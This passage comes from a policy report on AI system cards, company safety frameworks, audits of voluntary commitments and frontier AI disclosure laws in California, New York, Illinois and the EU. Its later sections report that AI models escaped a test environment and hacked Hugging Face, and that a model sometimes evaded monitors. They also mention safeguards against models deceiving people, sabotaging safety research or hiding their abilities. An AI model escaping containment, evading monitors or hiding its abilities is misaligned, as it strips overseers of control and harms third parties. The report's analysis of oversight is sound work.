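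A detailed report can also reveal failures that outsiders would not have found. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that it had run contractors' conversations without its bioweapon filters from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Jailbreak tests of the public product would not have caught this, so a company that had made the same mistake and published nothing would look safer.

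### Explaining a possible association

The results are compatible with a modest association between better documentation and stronger safeguards. Nearly all of it comes from a few companies, mostly Anthropic and OpenAI, which tend to do well on both, and xAI, which does badly on both. Adding more Claude and Grok models would add little evidence, since each company's models come from the same staff and habits.

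A correlation between documentation and safety would not show that writing a system card makes a model safer. Strong safeguards and long cards both require specialist staff, and FAR.AI attributes the best safeguards it tested to more than a year of steady investment. But Google has plenty of money and Gemini 3.1 Pro still did poorly, so money can't be the whole explanation, and a company's priorities probably matter more.

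Developers' own risk ratings could also explain the pattern. Google had rated Gemini 3.1 Pro below its thresholds for severe risk, and SpaceXAI had done the same for Grok 4.5 in biology and chemistry, whereas OpenAI had rated GPT-5.5 High for biology. Google and SpaceXAI may therefore have used lighter safeguards because they considered their models less dangerous. If so, the important question is whether those ratings were right.

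*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting separately on a model's documentation, outsiders' access to it, and its behaviour in tests. A better study would do this for several dozen models chosen in advance, including variants and models without model cards. The people scoring the documents would not know the test results, and the comparison would account for each model's capability and each developer's size.

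## Audits of voluntary commitments

Google published its Gemini 2.5 Pro report late, and critics accused it of breaking promises to governments. The most relevant are two sets of voluntary commitments that AI companies made at the White House in July 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Neither set carries penalties, so outside researchers have done most of the checking on whether companies comply.

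### What the companies promised

#### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House voluntary commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. Neither xAI nor any Chinese company signed.

In the sixth of the eight commitments, the companies promised to publish reports on significant new models, covering each model's capabilities, limits, appropriate and inappropriate uses, and effects on societal risks such as bias. The reports would also include the results of adversarial testing and the company's safety evaluations. The one exception is for dangerous-capability evaluations, which companies need to report only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose".

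According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies were making the commitments "immediately" and intended to follow them until regulations on the same subjects came into force. But the commitments set no deadline for publishing a report after a model's release, so publishing one three weeks later doesn't clearly break them.

The commitments also cover only some models. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the scope changed between the first two rounds. The July 2023 commitments covered models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. The September commitments covered models more powerful than the signing company's own most advanced model. The September version covers more models from smaller developers,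 which can easily beat their own last model without beating GPT-4.

The July wording is ambiguous because "current" could mean as of July 2023 or as of each model's release. If it means July 2023, the promise covers nearly every flagship model since 2024 and probably GPT-4.1. If it means the release date, the promise covers only models that beat everything already on the market, so a company could release a close runner-up without having to publish a report.

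#### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced 16 signatories to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine had already signed the White House's voluntary commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, France's Mistral, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, xAI, and China's Zhipu. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined on February 7, 2025, bringing the total to 20. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign, although both had joined the Chinese industry commitments two months earlier.

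The companies' main promise in the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024; full text in the policy archive AGORA) was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next AI summit, held in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025. They also promised "public transparency" about how they assess and manage those risks. However, a company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if it would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. It should still share the withheld details with trusted bodies, such as its home government.

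The commercial exception is broad because each company decides for itself when it applies. The companies also listed public reporting of capabilities, limitations and suitable uses among the best practices they would follow, but they did not specifically promise to publish safety test results for each model. A company could therefore argue that it had kept its Seoul promises even if it never published a system card.

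### The 2025 audit of the White House commitments

In August 2025, Wang and colleagues published scores for all 16 White House signatories. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. They searched by hand and with an AI search tool for evidence published by the companies by December 31, 2024, and ignored leaks and news reports. For indicators about a particular model, they used the company's flagship. Two team members independently scored every indicator and agreed 75.6% of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements.

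The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest (13%), but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The average is somewhat inflated because companies that don't make audio or images got full marks on the four indicators for watermarking them. Leaving those indicators out for every company lowers the average to about 47%.

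For most of the commitments, a low score is weak evidence that a company broke its promise. For example, a company may protect its model weights very well and have good reasons not to describe how. A low score on public reporting is stronger evidence, because the company promised to publish.

The average for public reporting was 64%. Anthropic earned all seven points, Amazon, Google, IBM and Nvidia six each, and OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Cohere five each. Apple earned one. The indicators themselves are more informative than these totals:

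| What the company reported | Companies (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | 16 |
| Unsuitable uses | 15 |
| Limitations | 12 |
| Suitable uses | 12 |
| Societal risks | 7 |
| Safety evaluations | 5 |
| Results of adversarial testing | 5 |

Companies earned 86% of the available points on the first four rows, which ordinary product documentation can satisfy, but only 35% on the last three. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got the point for safety evaluations, but only Anthropic and OpenAI also got the one for adversarial testing. Amazon, for instance, described its adversarial testing but not the results. Wan and colleagues found much the same pattern in the 2025 Stanford index.

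The audit by Wang and colleagues, like the indices, examined only one flagship model per company, so Anthropic's seven points don't show that it documented every model its promise covered.

### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul promise is easier to check because companies agreed to publish a specific document by a deadline. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) at the Oxford Internet Institute collected every public version of these frameworks, and the dates below come from that collection. The list of companies that never published comes from Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

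| First framework | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (May 17, 2024) |
| June and July 2024 | Naver, Magic |
| February 3 to 11, 2025 | Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (draft), Cohere |
| After the Paris summit | Nvidia (February 17, 2025) |
| Never | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |
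| Unclear | IBM, Samsung |

Eleven of the 20 signatories had published something by the end of the Paris summit. Nvidia published six days late, but only ten days after signing. xAI published a draft by the deadline but did not publish a final version until August 20, after it had released Grok 4.

None of the three Chinese signatories published a framework. MiniMax and 01.AI signed three days before the Paris summit began, so they could hardly have written one in time, but they still had not published one by the end of the year. Zhipu had the full nine months before the summit. The French company Mistral had nine months too and also missed the deadline, so the problem isn't limited to China.

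### How the frameworks rate

Stelling and colleagues, who work or worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, rated the 12 published frameworks in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42 with 24%, though SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched its best competitor on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve considerably by adopting practices that already exist.

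The overall scores reveal almost nothing about publication. Transparency of evaluation results makes up only 1.25% of the total, so a company could promise to publish nothing and barely lose a point. On that criterion alone, the scores were:

| Company | Transparency of evaluation results |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 77% |
| OpenAI, Microsoft | 64% |
| Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Cohere | 43% |
| Amazon, G42, Meta, xAI | 21% |
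| Magic, Naver | 0% |

Anthropic scored highest on this criterion because it promised summaries for the public, its staff, its board and the government. OpenAI promised to publish the scope of its tests and its reasons for deploying a model, but only for "major deployments". Google DeepMind said it aimed to inform government authorities if a model reached a critical level and posed a material risk to public safety, but did not commit to publishing results. No company promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, so all 12 scored zero for that part of the criterion.

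These scores measure what companies promised, and their practice can be better or worse. Google has published dangerous-capability results for several models, though it had not committed to doing so in the framework that Stelling and colleagues rated. xAI said in its framework that it would share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card.

### Undisclosed changes to the frameworks

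A framework is a less useful promise if the company can change it without anyone noticing. The Seoul signatories partly anticipated this when they agreed to announce any changes to their approaches publicly and give reasons. All 12 frameworks also include a policy on updates, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

Zhu checked how well the companies explain their revisions. The method has three steps:

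1. Break the older version of a framework into individual commitments, and find what became of each one in the newer version.
2. Decide whether each change is material, meaning that it alters what the commitment covers, the threshold that triggers it, who must act, how binding it is, what the company will disclose or what happens as a result.
3. Read the company's own account of the revision, such as a list of changes or an announcement, and decide whether someone who read only that would learn of the change.

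Many companies' accounts of their changes are vague, so Zhu calculated two rates of undisclosed changes. On the strict reading, a change is undisclosed unless the company identified it and its direction. On the lenient reading, a general mention of the subject counts as disclosure. For example, Google DeepMind made a threshold for automated AI research less precise by replacing an example of doubled progress relative to 2020–2024 with a comparison to "historical rates", but announced only that it had "sharpened" its definitions. This change is undisclosed on the strict reading but not on the lenient one.

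Companies published some account of the changes for eight of the 12 revisions that Zhu traced. Those eight revisions contained 392 material changes, of which companies left 64% undisclosed on the strict reading and 30% on the lenient one. The table combines each company's revisions.

| Company | Revisions traced | Material changes | Undisclosed (strict) | Undisclosed (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
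| Microsoft | 1 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver | 1 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| Meta | 1 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 59 | 63% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 2 | 165 | 62% | 24% |
| OpenAI | 1 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| xAI | 4 | 88 | No account | No account |

xAI is the clearest case, because it published no explanation for any of its four revisions. Zhu left its 88 changes out of the overall rates. Counting them as undisclosed would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient one to 43%. Some of these changes were important. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's draft contained specific capability thresholds, that Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and that xAI then dropped the thresholds from the final version. It is hard to reconcile such unexplained changes with what xAI agreed to in Seoul.

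The table is unfair to Anthropic in one respect, because for five other revisions the company published a marked-up copy showing every edit. No other company did this, and Zhu treats those revisions as fully disclosed. But Anthropic published no marked-up copy for its largest revision, in February 2026. It explained at length why it was giving up its promise to pause development unilaterally, without mentioning that it had also dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

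In the first version of its framework, OpenAI promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing. The second version leaves outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion, and none of the 12 items in OpenAI's list of changes covered this change.

Companies also failed to disclose some changes to their promises about publication. Revisions that came with an account of the changes contained 42 material changes to what companies said they would disclose. Of these, 69% were undisclosed on the strict reading and 29% on the lenient one.

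#### Whether the frameworks became weaker

Zhu found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies seem to mention weakenings about as often as strengthenings, but more vaguely. On the lenient reading of disclosure, they left 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings undisclosed. On the strict reading, the figures were 70% and 52%.

The 75% figure also leaves out 173 new commitments. Together with the strengthened ones, these slightly outnumber the commitments that companies weakened, removed or relocated, so it is misleading to say that three quarters of changes were weakenings. The counts don't show that the frameworks improved overall, because a new commitment may matter less than the one it replaces.

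The exact rates are also uncertain because Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of classification and Zhu was the only person to review it. When two other Claude models classified a sample of 50 items, they often disagreed with Zhu about whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly. Their strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%. The lenient rate is probably more reliable, because the models agreed with Zhu on 94% of the decisions that determine it.

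### What the promises changed

There is little sign that the White House commitments made companies publish more. OpenAI had already published a system card for GPT-4 before it signed, and Google reported on social impact more fully for PaLM 2, released before it signed, than for Gemini 2.0, released afterwards. The companies had promised to discuss bias, yet Reuel and colleagues found that reporting on bias declined after 2023. The comparison is rough because some of the releases they reviewed came from companies that hadn't signed, but a decline is not what one would expect if the promise had worked well.

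A journalist at MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories about their progress after a year, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found that the companies had done more on adversarial testing and watermarking than on public reporting.

The first seven signatories averaged 69% in the 2025 audit, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. The two groups signed only two months apart, so the extra time can't explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues think it more likely that the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments.

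The Seoul commitments had a more visible effect. Only three of the 16 original signatories had a framework before the summit, and ten had one by the deadline. Six companies published theirs in the nine days up to the end of the Paris summit, which strongly suggests that the deadline played a part. Some of them might have published a framework later anyway, as Magic did before it had signed anything. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* also allowed for early publication, stating that developers would publish frameworks "unless they have already done so".

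Publishing a framework did not quickly lead to better documentation of individual models. The documentation gaps for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 and Grok 4 all came within six months of the Paris summit, and by then Google, Meta and xAI each had a framework or a draft of one.

By July 2026, the five developers with substantial dangerous-capability results in the Future of Life Institute's table were also the five with frameworks. Of the four that had published almost nothing, Mistral and Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had not. Signing therefore made no visible difference unless the company also wrote a framework. Even then, the framework may not be why the company published results. A company willing to write one is probably also more willing to publish test results, and new laws had made frameworks binding for some developers.

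#### The argument from scope

The White House commitments cover only significant models within scope, and the Seoul commitments cover only frontier models. Companies can therefore argue that most of the disputed releases were never covered, and OpenAI defended the missing GPT-4.1 card in much this way. This is a reasonable reading of the commitments, so it would be wrong to count every undocumented release as a broken promise.

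The argument is weaker for flagship models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a flagship, so Google's better defence is that nobody had set a deadline for the report. xAI could point out that it never signed the White House commitments, but Grok 4 was its strongest model, and xAI had made its own promise to share results.

The companies also decide which models their commitments cover. The Seoul signatories defined frontier models as those that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, and Meta used similar wording in its own framework in February 2025. Zhu found that by March 28 Meta had narrowed the framework to exclude models that only match the most advanced ones, without changing its version number. Meta released Llama 4 the following month. The timing may be a coincidence, but people who had read the February framework would have been wrong about which models Meta had promised to assess.

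## Disclosure laws and the record of compliance

Since January 1, 2026, California law has required some of what AI companies promised at the White House and in Seoul. Large developers of frontier models must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a transparency report when they release a new model. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that apply from 2027, and the European Union's AI Act sets its own duties for general-purpose models. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 after a series of security incidents, but no authority is known to have penalised a company for a missing, late or incomplete safety document.

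### California's SB 53

SB 53 followed a failed attempt at stronger regulation. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. He then convened a group of experts, and legislators based SB 53 on their June 2025 report. An analysis for the California Assembly called the bill a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025.

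The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer", with more duties, if it and its affiliates had a combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

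| Developer | What its transparency report must contain |
|---|---|
| Every frontier developer | Company website, a way to contact the company, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use |
| Large frontier developers, in addition | Summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps taken under the company's framework |

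The report is due by the time a company deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Deployment means making the model available to a third party, so a release to a few business customers counts, even if the company calls it a preview. Access mainly for evaluation is exempt, so a company might try to postpone the report by describing its early customers as testers.

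A system card that includes this information satisfies the law. An ordinary product page would nearly cover the first row of the table. The second row is much closer to what readers of safety documentation want, but the law requires only summaries and doesn't prescribe particular tests. The summaries also need to cover only catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. A report could leave out bias, self-harm and child safety and still comply.

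Large developers must also publish a framework covering ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessment and the risks of using models internally. They must review it every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Each company chooses its own thresholds but violates the law if it fails to follow its framework.

Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This is better than an unexplained omission because readers at least learn that something is missing, but companies could still withhold a lot of information under the trade secrets exception.

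The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the basic report, but the penalty clause doesn't apply to them.

#### Which gaps the law covers

SB 53 deals with some kinds of missing documentation much better than others.

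| Gap in documentation | Treatment under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| No document for a frontier model | Violation |
| Document published after launch | Violation, unless the required information was already public |
| Variant covered only by the original model's card | Violation only if the variant is "substantially modified" |
| No dangerous-capability results | Probably a violation for a large developer whose framework calls for the assessment |
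| Unannounced change to a framework | Violation if the change is material |
| Unannounced edit to a system card | No specific rule |
| No document for a model below the threshold | Allowed |

The laws' clearest improvement on the voluntary commitments is a deadline. SpaceXAI published its card for Grok 4.5 six days late, which could be a violation if the model is above the threshold and the company hadn't published the required information elsewhere by launch. The same delay would not have broken any explicit rule in the White House commitments.

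Variants remain a problem because each company largely decides for itself when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Its framework has to explain how it makes that decision. OpenAI could plausibly argue that a Pro version, which has the same trained parameters as the base model, is not a modified model.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act originally differed more from California's SB 53 than it does now. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the amended act as aligned with SB 53. The two laws have the same thresholds and require the same contents in the transparency report.

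The main difference is that New York will have a regulator that can make rules. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a new office in the Department of Financial Services can add reporting or publication requirements if it thinks they would help safety and transparency. Large developers must file a statement identifying themselves and their main owners, and the office will publish a list of those that have filed. With that list, outsiders would no longer have to guess which companies think the law applies to them.

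Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, goes further by requiring audits. From January 1, 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The act also requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable, which would make published documents much easier to count.

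According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit requirements begin a year later. The clause on transparency reports has no start date of its own, so it presumably applies from 2027. It is less clear how a company would summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require, though companies covered by SB 53 will already have one.

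The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of such models must assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep technical documentation. These duties began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

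The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a framework and give the Commission's AI Office a model report for each covered model. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, has to show compliance another way.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits 2028 | August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
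| Training threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Main public documents | Framework, transparency report | Framework, transparency report | Framework, transparency report, redacted audit | Summary of training content; safety summaries where needed |
| Main confidential documents | Incident reports, internal-use summaries | Incident reports, internal-use summaries | Incident reports, internal-use summaries, full audit | Full framework, model report, incident reports |
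| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Illinois penalties come from the version of the bill that the Illinois General Assembly considered before final passage.

#### Public documents and private filings

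The American laws make the documents about a released model public but keep most information about incidents and internal use confidential. In California, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their internal-use risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. People can't get these summaries or the incident reports through a public records request. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report on incidents, containing only anonymous and aggregated information.

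The EU relies much more on private documents. Under the Code, a company publishes summaries of its framework and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's full framework for California but only the public summary of a longer document for the EU.

An EU model report could therefore be thorough while the public gets a thin model card or nothing. This resembles China's filing system, except that the EU's rules focus on severe risks. A regulator can probably do more with the full report than most readers could, but customers, researchers and people who build on a model benefit only if the regulator acts or the company publishes it.

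#### Open-weight models

None of the three American laws exempts open-weight models. They define deployment to include making a model available for "modification" or "copying", so uploading weights to Hugging Face counts. The transparency report is due when the developer uploads the weights, which is the right time because the developer can't undo the release.

The EU exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if they pose systemic risk. Developers of exempt models must still publish a summary of their training content and have a copyright policy.

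These rules could also cover Chinese developers. Alibaba's revenue is far above $500 million, so California would require a full transparency report from it for any Qwen model above the threshold, if the law applies to the model's release. It is unclear whether any Qwen model is above the threshold, and the state could have difficulty collecting a penalty from a company in Hangzhou. The definition counts computing that a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model", but it leaves unclear whether a company that makes a small change to someone else's very large open-weight model becomes a frontier developer itself.

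### The allegations against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 over four releases in 2026. OpenAI had published a system card for each. The disputes are about whether the company followed its own framework, and OpenAI denies any violation.

#### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in early February. It was the company's first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the older safety framework OpenAI had written for itself. The Midas Project said that the framework required special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release.

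OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The company said the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), and that its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the model's system card.

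The reply has two weaknesses. First, OpenAI said it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies, while the Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Second, a system card is an odd place to clarify what a framework means. If the clarification narrowed the promise, it was arguably a material change, and OpenAI would have had to publish a modified framework with a justification. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find the original wording ambiguous.

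SB 53 makes an exception for misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but not for failing to follow a framework. So although OpenAI may be right about what it meant, a court would have to decide what the promise required. This gives companies a reason to write more clearly or to promise less.

#### Missing risk tiers

The September allegation concerns the newer Frontier Governance Framework, which names four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Midas Project said OpenAI had assigned no risk tiers to the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

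OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). It said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to severe risks, and that the newer document explained how its practices met specific legal requirements. The system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra did report evaluations under the Preparedness Framework, including Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity.

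How serious the omission is depends on the category.

| Category | Tiers in OpenAI's framework | What a reader could learn without a published tier |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three | Critical in the older framework closely matches Tier 3 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three | High for biology and chemistry closely matches Tier 2 |
| Harmful manipulation | None defined | No tier to report |
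| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | Little, apart from results on AI self-improvement |

The missing tiers for cyberattacks and biological weapons are mostly a formal problem, because a careful reader could work them out from the older ratings. OpenAI has defined no tiers for manipulation, which California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include anyway.

Loss of control is more serious. SB 53 lists a model evading its developer's control as a way a catastrophe could happen, but the Preparedness Framework has no category for it. OpenAI's Tier 2 describes a model that can reliably avoid detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning. Since OpenAI had disclosed that Astra sometimes evaded monitors in tests, readers would reasonably want to know whether the company thought this put the model in Tier 2.

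The framework's wording gives OpenAI some protection. The company uses tiers to estimate risks only "where appropriate and practicable", and it doesn't explicitly promise to publish a tier for each model. But the framework also describes reviewing the tiers for every category before accepting the remaining risk. If OpenAI did that review for Astra, the law seems to require a summary of the result. If it didn't, it has to explain why assessing loss of control wasn't practicable for its most capable model. The Midas Project therefore seems to have a reasonable case, though the case depends on each model being above the computing threshold, which outsiders can't easily confirm.

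Both allegations started with documents OpenAI had published, so a vaguer framework would have made the company harder to accuse. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, said in February that the law requires little, since a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed.

### What authorities have done

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has investigated and sued OpenAI, but mainly over its conduct during development and testing. When Fortune asked about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, his office said it was committed to enforcing state law but wouldn't confirm or deny any investigation.

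The later cases began with an incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which its models broke out of a contained test environment and exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet. In September, California Attorney General Bonta's office opened a formal investigation of the resulting cyberattack on Hugging Face, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The office served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. It was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to its own *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

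In mid-November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of deceptive safety claims. Deception and public nuisance claims long predate SB 53, and it is unclear whether the suit includes a claim under the new law. Even if it does not, a ruling that OpenAI's safety claims were deceptive could make developers more careful about what they write in system cards.

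Duball mentions reports of a Federal Trade Commission probe of OpenAI and other developers, and a new framework from President Trump under which companies would regulate themselves. Neither is a penalty for missing documentation. New York and Illinois can't enforce their laws yet because the laws haven't taken effect.

The EU inquiries were at an early stage on December 5, 2026. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. A plan to investigate doesn't establish that either company broke the law, and the inquiries seem to be mainly about containment rather than what the companies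 published.

### Internal use before release

A transparency report is due when a company deploys a model, but a model can cause harm before then. The Hugging Face incident involved models in a test environment, so a rule requiring documents at launch would not have helped. A company can also use a powerful model internally for months, for example to write code or do research, without having to publish a report on it.

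SB 53 addresses internal use in three ways. A company's framework must cover it, large developers must send the state confidential summaries of their assessments, and developers must report "critical safety incidents". OpenAI's framework applies to internal models only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model gets around oversight.

In OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident, a model escaped and broke into other systems, but even this may not have met the definition of a critical safety incident.

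| Type of critical safety incident | Whether an escape like this would qualify |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights that causes death or injury | No, unless it affected a frontier model's weights and hurt someone |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Only if the harm meets the law's very high threshold |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | No, unless someone was hurt |
| Deception of the developer to subvert its controls, showing materially greater catastrophic risk | Possibly, depending on how the model escaped |

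The last type excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to bring it out. A company could argue that this excludes an escape during a hacking test, though the argument would be weak if the test wasn't meant to include an escape. The New York and Illinois laws set shorter reporting deadlines but use practically the same definition, so they wouldn't fix this problem. The public learned about the escape because OpenAI disclosed it, and even if OpenAI had to report it to California, the report would be confidential.

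Legislators considered a more open version of SB 53. A draft from August 2025 included a provision called "Internal use assessment publication", according to Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025). Under the final law, the assessments go only to the state. The legislature justified this by saying that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

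That is a good reason to keep some details private, such as an unrepaired flaw in a company's monitoring, but a weaker reason to withhold everything. Developers can already redact transparency reports to protect public safety and cybersecurity, and the same rule could work for internal-use summaries, perhaps published after a delay of a few months. A short public version could state when internal use began, which assessments the company ran, and whether it changed its safeguards.

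New York could test a version of this idea without a new law, because its regulator may consider requiring companies to publish more information, including after a critical safety incident. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, also argues that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The report warns that such incidents are likely to become more frequent and more consequential as models improve.

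### Frontier models below the threshold

Training compute is becoming a poor guide to which models are at the frontier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published by Anthropic on December 4, 2026, chief science officer Jared Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

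SB 53 therefore didn't require transparency reports for most of that year's Claude models. If Anthropic had trained even one model above the threshold, it would still be a large frontier developer and would need a framework, but the framework and the reports have to cover only frontier models as the law defines them. This gap hasn't mattered much in Anthropic's case because it has kept publishing long system cards anyway. It would matter more with a developer that publishes only what is legally required.

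Better training methods will probably widen the gap. If they cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two thirds each year, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train in 2026 could be matched in 2027 with about 7 × 10^25.

| Year | Operations needed for the same ability (invented data) | Above California's threshold | Above the EU's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.0 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
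| 2027 | 6.7 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2028 | 2.2 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2029 | 7.4 × 10^24 | No | No |

The newest models may use more computing than this, so some will stay above the threshold. But developers could soon have no duty to document new models with abilities that were alarming in 2026. California's legislators expected something like this, writing in the law's findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require additional legislation. They seem not to have expected leading models from a leading company to fall below the threshold within a year.

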